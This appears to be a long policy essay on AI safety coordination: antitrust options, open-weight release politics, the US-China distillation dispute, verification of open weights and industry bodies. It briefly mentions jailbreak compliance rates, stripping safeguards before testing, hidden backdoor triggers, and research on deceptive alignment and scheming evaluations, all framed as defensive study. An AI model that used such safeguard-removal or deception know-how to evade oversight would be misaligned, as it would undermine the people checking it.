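Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption but not of safety work itself. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that job before him, told The Verge that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

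In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies were still seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce survey, published on 17 November, opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance.

Woodward's department was considering new guidance in September, but neither agency appears to have issued any since. The options offer quite different levels of protection.

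| Option | What it would give companies | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| DOJ business review letter | The department's view of one specific plan | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| General guidance | The agencies' view of common kinds of cooperation | Private suits, and a later administration can withdraw it |
| NCRPA notification | The rule of reason and lower damages for joint research | Agreements to delay or withhold models |
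| Exemption by Congress | Protection from antitrust suits over the conduct it covers | Disputes about what it covers |
| Law that requires a pause | No antitrust liability for obeying | What the companies agree beyond the requirement |

Agencies can withdraw guidance quickly, as the DOJ and FTC did in December 2024 with general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had been in place since 2000. Those guidelines included a safe zone for joint research if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. That would help little at the frontier, where nearly all the companies may be part of the coordination. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to new guidelines than his remark about moats suggests.

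The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrow antitrust exemption, the *Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act*. According to Felstead, the May 2025 version would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk. The DOJ and FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. For open-weight developers, the definition of "frontier model risk" would matter most, because they need protection for warnings about released weights as well as closed models.

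The labs have since put more effort into asking for binding rules. OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require labs to submit new models to independent evaluators, and a bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the draft leaves out ideas about pacing because the company was still working out whether they could become law.

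On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. That would solve the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying the law. But eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed nothing, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A power to block open-weight models would be useful only before their release.

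### Who profits from open models

Closed labs sell access to their models, and open models limit what they can charge. When a developer publishes its weights, any company with enough servers can offer the model. These companies then compete until the price is close to the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Anthropic can't match that price on a comparable model and also pay for training the next one. It therefore has a commercial reason to support strict release rules, apart from any safety reasons.

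Nvidia has the opposite interest. It sells processors to closed labs, open-weight developers and hosting companies. If open models make AI cheaper and more companies run their own, Nvidia can sell to more customers. A rule that kept strong models private would leave it more dependent on a few large buyers.

Open-weight developers give up most of the income from selling access to their models in order to attract users, who build on the models, write software for them and learn to prefer them. Alibaba's Qwen has more than 151,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models have. Developers can then earn money by hosting their own models, offering fine-tuning or selling cloud services. They can't easily stop releasing weights, because users chose them for the weights.

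These commercial interests don't conflict much over fixing curl or running a shared test program, which helps explain why both sides take part in that work. They conflict directly over release rules, so an argument from Anthropic for withholding weights, or from Nvidia for publishing them, needs checking against evidence from someone who sells neither models nor chips.

### The open letter of July 2026

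On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in his first post on X. US officials were debating restrictions on open-weight models after the attack on Hugging Face, although the attacking agents ran on closed models.

The signatories argued that American leadership depends on spreading AI through the economy rather than controlling one dominant model. They said open weights save smaller companies the cost of training a model from scratch, keep the gains from going only to a few businesses, and give organisations more control over their data. They also defended distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, as a legitimate technique. They wanted governments to address unlawful extraction from closed models with targeted measures instead of broad restrictions.

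Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* lists Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir among the first signatories. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX added their support later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pointed to more than 300 million downloads of Gemma.

Signing required little of OpenAI and Google. The letter opposed blanket restrictions but did not commit anyone to publish a model, so both companies could support it and keep their best models closed. They also stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which requires more of its members. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would make sacrifices for openness.

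Anthropic backed neither the letter nor the Alliance. Shivam reports that Anthropic rejected the claim that openness inherently favours defenders. It was also in a dispute with Chinese developers over distillation, which it believes lets a competitor copy a model's abilities cheaply and leave out the safeguards. Both objections apply to specific passages or assumptions in the letter. But Anthropic also had the clearest commercial reason to refuse, since it sells access to closed models and has no popular open model like Gemma to promote.

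Neither side can claim a general rule about how open models affect defenders. Hugging Face needed an open model during the July attack, but GLM-5.3 has since produced working browser exploits. The letter did not address release timing, so supporting it is consistent with wanting developers to release their strongest models in stages.

### Whether safety rules protect the largest labs

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argues that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He objects that large labs can afford the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't.

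The arithmetic supports his argument about costs. As an illustration, if independent tests cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%.

Other critics are harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also doubts the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The concern is reasonable because an evaluator may hesitate to fail a client that pays it so much. A public body could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee from the company.

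Amodei (2026) responds to the general suspicion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt safety methods that one company has published, partly because good practices attract staff and customers. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

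The delay is a real sacrifice and some evidence of sincerity. But the critics don't need to prove bad faith, since a sincere company can still propose a rule that hurts its competitors. The Race to the Top is a better answer to the critics on free tools than on compulsory audits, because a small developer can download a filter for free but has to pay for an audit.

The most useful reply is that Amodei wants to regulate frontier companies, which would spare the small custom models that Sacks mentions. That works for now, but open models trail the frontier by months, so a fixed capability threshold that covers only a few labs today could cover much smaller developers within a year or two. It should cover them for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's size. Congress would then have to pay for small developers' tests or accept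 that the rule favours large developers.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed giving labs an antitrust safe harbour for cooperating on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, any lab that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

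The institute mainly aims to give companies an American alternative to Chinese open models. It argues that American releases are now too irregular for developers to plan around. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested.

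Those results suggest a benefit for honest users. A hospital that replaced a DeepSeek agent with gpt-oss would probably be harder to attack. The switch would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because users can remove the refusals from both models.

Independent evaluation is the part of the proposal that would most improve safety. At present a developer can publish weights without an outside test, and the trade would give labs a reason to accept one. But a release schedule puts pressure on the evaluators. If a lab lost its safe harbour whenever a model failed, both the lab and the government would want the model to pass. A failed test should therefore postpone the release without ending the safe harbour, and the evaluators should be free to say that no version is safe to publish.

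The labs may not think the bargain worth accepting. Officials already consider most threat sharing lawful, so a lab would be giving away valuable weights mainly for protection against private lawsuits. A safe harbour for slowing development together would be worth much more to the labs but much harder to defend to Ferguson and the other sceptics. A lab with no suitable model to release would also have less legal protection when it warned others about an attack, which would be bad for everyone, including open-weight developers.

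The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the labs' business. Cybersecurity risks may leave no model that meets all three conditions. To win programmers from GLM-5.3, an American model would probably have to write better code, which may also make it better at writing exploits. If Chinese developers responded with stronger releases, American labs would have to keep up with them under the schedule.

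American developers could compete in other ways first. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Meta or Google could relax the licence on a model it has already published, which would make the model more attractive to businesses without releasing any new capability. Congress could also fund independent pre-release testing for any developer willing to undergo it, and protect companies that share information about threats, whether or not they publish their weights.

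## Coordination with Chinese open-weight developers

Safety coordination that includes only American and European companies leaves out the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples, all Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best closed models by about three months in early December, and the best American one trailed by about six.

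Chinese models are also popular outside China. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. The ranking is based on how much text each model processes, so it reflects price as well as ability. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, even though China bans the site.

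A flaw in Qwen can hurt American companies that have built products on it. A lab that reports the flaw to Alibaba protects those companies even if Alibaba never reports flaws in return. Agreeing on release rules is harder, because Western developers that hold back a model gain little if Moonshot or DeepSeek soon publishes a comparable one.

### The distillation dispute

The American labs and Chinese developers spent much of 2026 arguing about distillation. To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Training on good answers to many programming tasks can make the new model better at programming at a fraction of the usual cost.

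On 12 February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked some of the traffic to Moonshot because request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. It said MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the launch.

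Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks. The operators mainly targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic abilities, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Alibaba did not comment to Eastland, but Shivam reports that it denied the allegations.

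Those figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 27 a day. A busy programmer could send that many, so no single account would necessarily look suspicious. Anthropic would have had to find what the accounts had in common, such as similar prompts or shared payment details. Outsiders can't check its conclusion without the same logs.

The US government has since backed the general accusation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint warning. The agencies said the distillation campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The warning is better evidence than a company's claim, although the agencies are not neutral and may have relied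 partly on the companies' logs. Z.ai's inclusion is awkward because the company has also delayed a release on safety grounds and helped write a framework for others.

#### Copied abilities and missing safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation, its term for unauthorised and harmful copying, warns that malicious actors can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures. This is plausible. If every prompt is about programming, the original model's answers contain few refusals, so a new model trained on them learns to program without learning what to decline. Training on Claude's answers also does not reproduce the classifiers and account bans that protect Claude.

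However, a Chinese developer can add its own safety training, and anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway. Missing refusals therefore matter mostly to honest users. The larger danger is that distillation brings harmful abilities to open-weight models sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Anthropic argued in its letter that distillation could speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview. There seems to be no public estimate of how many months distillation saves.

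Chen and Zhang, who write for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is widely used to make models smaller and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. The open letter that Nvidia's chief executive shared in July also defended distillation as a legitimate technique.

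Shivam adds that Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly identified itself as Qwen in some Chinese-language tests, which led to claims that Anthropic's model had absorbed Qwen's outputs. Whether Claude calls itself Qwen or a Chinese model calls itself Claude, the mistake is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because any lab that trains on web pages will pick up text written by other companies' chatbots.

Both sides agree that distillation is an ordinary method. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and the US agencies say much the same. They object to false accounts, hidden proxies and broken terms of service, so defending the method doesn't answer their complaint. But breaking the terms of service does not in itself endanger the public, and Anthropic also has a financial interest. Eastland reports that private investors valued the company at $965 billion as it prepared to go public, and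 that Anthropic's letter also supported controls on chip exports and asked for penalties against companies that distil American models. A Chinese developer therefore has some reason to see the safety argument as part of a trade dispute.

Hedlin suggests that closed labs sell American open-weight labs the right to distil their models. Such a licence could require the buyer to run agreed safety tests before publishing its weights. American politics probably rules out selling one to Alibaba for now, but doing so would at least shift the dispute from theft to price and conditions.

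### Shared evidence and its effect on trust

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The exchange makes sense because a group that loses its Claude accounts may turn to GPT or Gemini, and a warning would help the other labs recognise it.

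It also makes the Forum a poor place to start working with Chinese developers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the three labs as joining forces to curb Chinese competitors. If the Forum invited Z.ai to report a near miss, Z.ai would have to consider that Forum members were collecting evidence against it and asking the US government to punish companies like it. The Forum lets members use reports only for safety and security, but Z.ai couldn't check whether they complied, and they might well count action against distillation as security.

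The distrust is mutual. Anthropic would hesitate to send details of a new Claude jailbreak to a company it believes runs fake Claude accounts. The two sides could exchange safety reports more easily through a body that took no part in the distillation dispute, perhaps one hosted by a safety institute in a third country such as Singapore.

### Workshops, commitments and standards

Concordia AI has organised some of the most relevant meetings. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Z.ai, acknowledges two workshops in 2026. Concordia co-hosted one, on managing the risks of open weights, at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference in Paris. It held the other, on governance, with the research non-profit FAR.AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

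The framework incorporated comments from the participants and feedback from Stephen Casper, the American computer scientist who co-wrote the list of open problems in open-weight safety. Research from Britain and the United States has therefore reached a leading Chinese developer without an agreement between governments. These contacts require few resources and don't require anyone to disclose secrets. But they depend heavily on one organisation and a small circle of researchers, and attending a workshop does not oblige a company to change its next release.

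Some Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which include provisions on safety teams and red-teaming. Both sets of commitments are useful mainly because outsiders can ask a company whether a particular release met them.

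Chinese official bodies have also begun to address open models. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends that open-source model developers and communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. Loke and Casper report that China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

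They also note that Chinese AI rules focus heavily on controlling content. A model could therefore pass a Chinese safety review largely for reasons that an American institute would consider irrelevant. Cyber misuse would be a better subject for a first common test, since institutes in both countries already test open models for it.

### The dialogue between governments

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments signalled that they wanted further talks on AI. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the summit's agenda, though Loke and Casper point out that neither government had confirmed this.

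The leaders met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American side expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

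Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. He and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

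Bessent's promise on testing matters most for open weights, because a Chinese developer can still act on a test result before release. An exchange of methods might begin with techniques researchers have already made public for removing a model's safeguards before testing it. The incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese host. It is less clear whether a tester who found a backdoor in Qwen could report it through the channel. Neither government appears to have said what counts as a serious incident or whether companies can send reports.

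Loke and Casper propose a US-China technical working group that would meet regularly, take advice from leading developers and eventually draft standards for high-risk open-weight models. The group could begin without a treaty, and it would give engineers a place to settle misunderstandings that presidents and treasury secretaries are unlikely to notice.

### Testing a rival's model without entering its offices

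Loke and Casper think open weights suit cooperation between rivals because each side can check the other's models at home. CAISI can download a GLM model, remove its safeguards and measure how well it attacks software. Z.ai or a Chinese university can repeat the test on the same file and dispute the result. Neither side has to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre or trust that a company's online service runs the model it claims to.

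Outsiders can test open weights directly, which is an advantage over most arms control, where a country can hide what inspectors want to count. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with Kimi K3. But testing the weights would settle only some of the questions that a release agreement would raise.

| Question | What a tester can learn from the weights | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
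| How dangerous is this model? | Its scores with and without safeguards | What a more skilled team could get out of it |
| What did the developer train it on? | Whether it knows a particular subject | Whether the developer used a data filter or a rival's outputs |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Whether suspected triggers set one off | Triggers that no tester has thought of |
| What will the developer release next? | How quickly earlier models improved | What its unreleased models can do |

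The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that outsiders need the data and code as well as the weights to reproduce a model's training. The weights therefore can't settle the distillation dispute or show whether a company intends to keep a promise.

Timing is a bigger problem. Anyone can inspect weights after publication, but by then nobody can recall them. A test could affect the release only if Z.ai showed its unreleased model to CAISI, an agency of the US government, which accuses Z.ai of theft. Doing so would again require the trust that open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

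One way to keep part of the advantage is for each developer to run an agreed test before release and publish the score. The other country's institute could repeat the test once the weights were out. This would be too late to stop that release, but exposing a false score would damage the developer's credibility before the next one.

Such a check would catch only large lies. Suppose Z.ai reported that a model had built a working exploit in 20 of 410 attempts, and CAISI later counted 50 in the same number of attempts, using the same software around the model. If the true success rate was the same in both tests, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. If Z.ai had reported 40, chance would produce the gap about one time in four, so CAISI could not show that the report was false. Attempts on the same flaw also tend to succeed or fail together, so real results would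 vary more than these estimates assume. The two sides would need to agree on a large test, the software around the model and how big a difference requires an explanation.

#### One side has more to show

Verification through weights is currently lopsided. American institutes can download the best models of several Chinese companies, while Chinese institutes can download gpt-oss, Gemma and Ergo but not the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. An agreement limited to open weights would therefore subject China's leading products to scrutiny but not America's.

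Hedlin warns that such a proposal could look like a pretext for crippling China's AI industry. He argues that the United States should develop frontier open-weight models so that both governments' commitments would be comparable. Loke and Casper see a similar temptation to use safety standards as a weapon. However, publishing stronger American weights to make safety talks easier would increase the risk the talks are meant to address. American companies could start with less risk by applying any proposed test to the open models they already publish and releasing the full results. They could also publish the same scores for their closed models, although Chinese institutes could not verify those themselves.

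### Legal and political limits

American export controls can apply to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign persons from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. While such an order is in force, a lab can't offer a Chinese host emergency help with its best model. The department also added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology.

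On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies now need licences to ship those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless they are headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. The rule still allows safety research, but developers short of computing power may cut testing before training. American institutes could run some tests that need a lot of computing power on Chinese weights themselves, without exporting chips. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity.

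Congress may make joint work riskier still. In June, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to have improperly used the outputs of American models to train competing models. House members proposed a related measure, and Eastland reported that the Senate amendment's chances were unclear. If Alibaba were blacklisted or sanctioned under such a law, an American lab might have to abandon a joint project with it. The Pentagon had already added Alibaba to its list of companies that allegedly support China's armed forces. Alibaba denies the allegation and is challenging the listing in court.

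These lists also complicate membership in American-led bodies. The Linux Foundation vets applicants to the Open Secure AI Alliance, and a Chinese applicant would probably need a much closer legal review than a German one. Separately, Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to China's industry ministry within two days. An American company that privately warned a Chinese one about an unpatched flaw might therefore be informing the Chinese government as well.

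Some people in the United States want to go further and restrict open-weight models altogether. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. A ban on Chinese weights would be hard to enforce, since anyone can copy the files. It would also keep American safety researchers from legally testing the models they most need to understand, unless it included an exemption for research.

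Publishing safety work avoids many of these obstacles. A lab that publishes a data filter or a test program doesn't have to send anything to a listed company, and Chinese developers can use it without joining an American body. Open-source maintainers already connect the two sides indirectly. Anthropic and Z.ai have each scanned hundreds of projects for flaws, and a maintainer who receives reports of the same bug from both can fix it without the companies contacting each other.

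## How industry bodies and company teams change what further effort can achieve

In 2022, people outside the labs still expected to do much of the work of getting AI companies to cooperate on safety. AI safety groups and effective altruists, members of a movement to do the most good with their time and money, had put a lot of resources into coordination between the big labs. In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger saw few large successes, perhaps because the labs did not yet have much to coordinate on.

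Hubinger expected the lack of successes to make later cooperation harder. He compared people trying to influence the labs to American presidents, who gain influence when Congress passes their bills and lose it when the bills fail. He therefore advised starting with small, clear agreements. The comparison has a weakness, since a lab that accepts an undemanding measure has not shown that it will accept a demanding one.

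About a week later, in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger proposed that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a small agreement to look for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, and to run experiments to predict when it might occur. Some companies now do similar work. Anthropic's Petri scores models for deception, and Thinking Machines had Apollo Research check Inkling for scheming. The companies had their own reasons for these tests, so it is hard to credit the proposal for them.

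A reader of *AI coordination needs clear wins* asked Hubinger to lead the effort, talk to people in the field and publish a plan with benchmarks for progress. Nobody clearly had that job in 2022, but several organisations now employ people to do parts of it.

### The bodies founded since 2023

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. That December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI development. *AI Alliance launches* (Alsop, 2023) lists Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Linux Foundation and the Partnership on AI among the alliance's first members. Weiss (2023) reported that the founders were still working out how to govern it. In June 2025 the alliance became two linked non-profits, one for research and education and the other for technology and advocacy (AI Alliance, 2025).

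A newer body, the Agentic AI Foundation, works on common standards for AI agents. It reports that it grew to 305 members in under a year (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

| Founded | Body | Who started or funds it | Members | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Fees from member companies | Six large AI companies | Good practice, research and private reports on frontier safety |
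| December 2023 | AI Alliance | Started by IBM and Meta | More than 180 organisations by June 2025 | Open AI research, tools and advocacy |
| 2025 | ROOST | Technology companies, philanthropies and universities | A community of safety teams | Open-source safety tools |
| December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation | Members in several tiers | 305 by October 2026 | Shared standards for agents |
| June 2026 | Akrites | Member fees, lent engineers and the Alpha-Omega fund | Labs, banks, security vendors and others | Repair and disclosure of open-source flaws |
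| July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | Started by Nvidia, now under the Linux Foundation | More than 120 by August 2026 | Open tools for AI safety and security |

None of these bodies was set up mainly to bring frontier labs and open-weight developers together on model safety. None of the FMF's six members specialises in open-weight models, and the AI Alliance's advocacy arm exists partly to support open-source AI. Meta helped found the AI Alliance and belongs to the FMF, so it was well placed to connect the two groups. But since it put Muse Spark behind an API, it has had less in common with developers who publish their best models.

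Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026. So an American-led body can admit a Chinese company, at least when that body works on technical standards. Z.ai would be harder to admit because it is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List.

### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) admits companies that can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish its guidelines for dealing with them. It must also support outside research and evaluations, commit to funding the FMF for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.

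The best open-weight models should meet the capability requirement for membership in the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for this purpose, as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only a few months.

On paper, Z.ai could also make a fair case on safety. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, helped write a risk framework for open weights and delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. DeepSeek would find this harder because its R1 documentation mentioned none of the five safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. A small research group such as EleutherAI would fail the capability requirement however careful it was. Hugging Face might qualify as a company that deploys frontier models at scale, depending on whether the FMF counts hosting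 other developers' models as deployment.

The cost would exclude many others. The FMF's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, records $2 million in membership dues, at a time when four companies had directors on the board. The following year, the FMF had six member companies and $3 million in revenue. Both totals are consistent with a fee of $500,000 per company per year, or $1.5 million over the required three years. This fee is inferred, and some companies may pay more than others.

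According to the filing, only existing voting members can appoint new ones, and each chooses one director. Z.ai could therefore meet every published requirement and still need the approval of American competitors. The US government has also accused Z.ai of distilling American models. The written criteria allow some open-weight developers to join, but the vote probably keeps out the strongest Chinese ones.

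### Staff and money

The FMF started small. It hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024. In the year to June 2024 it spent just over $1 million, including about $402,000 on staff and $202,000 on lawyers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* doesn't give the number of staff, but the budget puts a rough upper limit on it. At $200,000 per person, the FMF's entire 2025 revenue of $3 million would have paid for 15 people. The true number was probably well below that, because administration and fundraising took 39% of spending and some of the programme money must have gone on things other than staff. For comparison, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing alone.

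The FMF also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million fund that pays for outside research. The money came from the four founding companies and donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. That leaves less than $2.8 million, which the FMF plans to spend on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

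Two job notices from the Frontier Model Forum describe what its paid coordinators do. The *Director of Programs*, a post advertised until December 2025, would lead workshops with experts from the member companies, find points of agreement and take joint documents through several rounds of review. The director would also keep in regular touch with the companies' research teams to find gaps in their safety practices. The *AI Biosecurity Manager* would look for agreement on biological threats and run discussions under the information-sharing agreement. This work is close to what outsiders hoped to do in 2022.

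### Coordination staff inside the companies

Four of the six company representatives on the FMF's board have policy or public-affairs titles, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The FMF's tax filing lists each company director as working an average of one hour a week. That is enough time to approve a budget or a document, but other people must do the detailed work.

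Some of those people are security specialists. When the Frontier Model Forum released its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Amazon's statement came from a vice president of security and Anthropic's from its head of public affairs, who thanked security experts across the member companies. Policy staff evidently speak for the companies on work that engineers helped to do. An outsider with a technical proposal therefore needs to reach both groups, since the engineers can judge whether it works and the policy staff may have to approve it.

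Companies also have staff who deal directly with open-source projects. An Anthropic employee reported the Linux networking flaw, and OpenAI staff worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard. But the companies pay outsiders for much of this work. Anthropic relies on six security firms to help check its findings, and OpenAI started Patch the Planet with engineers from Trail of Bits. A larger company budget for coordination can therefore create more paid work for outsiders.

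OpenAI is also preparing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In December 2026, *AI #197*, an issue of Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, described OpenAI's announcement as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". How useful they are will depend on what they can see and whether they may warn anyone outside the company.

### Why another outsider might add little

Paid staff at the FMF and the companies now do much of what an independent broker would have done in 2022. They know the engineers and have access to confidential information. An outsider who tries to arrange another meeting between OpenAI and Anthropic may only take up the time of people who already meet.

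The value of adding people to a task could fall quickly. Suppose, as a simple model, that the total value of the work grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it. The nth person then adds roughly 1/n, so the fiftieth adds about a tenth as much as the fifth. Under this model, a donor who would gladly have paid for a fifth broker has less reason to pay for a fiftieth.

The curve is an assumption, and it applies only to people working on the same task. Suppose fifty people arrange cooperation between large labs and one person helps small developers. A newcomer who also helped small developers would be the second person on that task. On a logarithmic curve, the second person adds about 34 times as much as the fiftieth. Even if helping small developers mattered only a tenth as much, the newcomer would do more than three times as much good there as with the large labs.

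The FMF's budget is too small to employ anything like fifty people, which also suggests that its own work is not very crowded. Company teams may be much larger, but they serve their employers' interests. Anthropic's staff, for example, have little reason to spend a month helping a competitor's users unless Anthropic benefits too.

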